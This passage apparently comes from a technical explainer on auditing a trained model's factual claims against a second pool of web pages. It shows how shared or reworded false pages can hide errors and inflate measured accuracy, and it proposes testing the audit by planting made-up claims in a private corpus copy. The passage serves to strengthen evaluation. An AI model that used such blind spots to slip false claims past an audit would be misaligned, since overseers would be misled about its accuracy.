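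The automatic part of the audit fails if both pools contain the same false pages. In the example, at least 19% of all claims were false but passed. Suppose the figure is exactly 19%, and the second pool also supports 60% of those false claims, perhaps because it contains copies of the same pages. The audit would then reject only 7.6% of all claims and measure an accuracy of 0.82 instead of 0.71. If the second pool supported all of the false claims, the audit would measure 0.90 and show no gap.

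Pools of pages from different search engines can easily overlap, since the engines index the same web. Removing shared addresses isn't enough, because a reworded copy on another site can support the same error. Grouping pages by origin catches only some of these copies.

A developer could test the audit by adding pages with made-up claims to a private copy of the training corpus and leaving them out of the second pool. If the policy learned the false claims and the audit failed to flag them, the audit would be too weak. Passing the test would show only that the audit can detect false claims from pages missing from the second pool.

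Human checkers can make the same mistake if they search the web and find the same pages. Their checks are most useful when they consult the primary source, such as a company register for a founding date or a court record for a ruling. This takes longer, and some claims have no primary source that a checker can reach.
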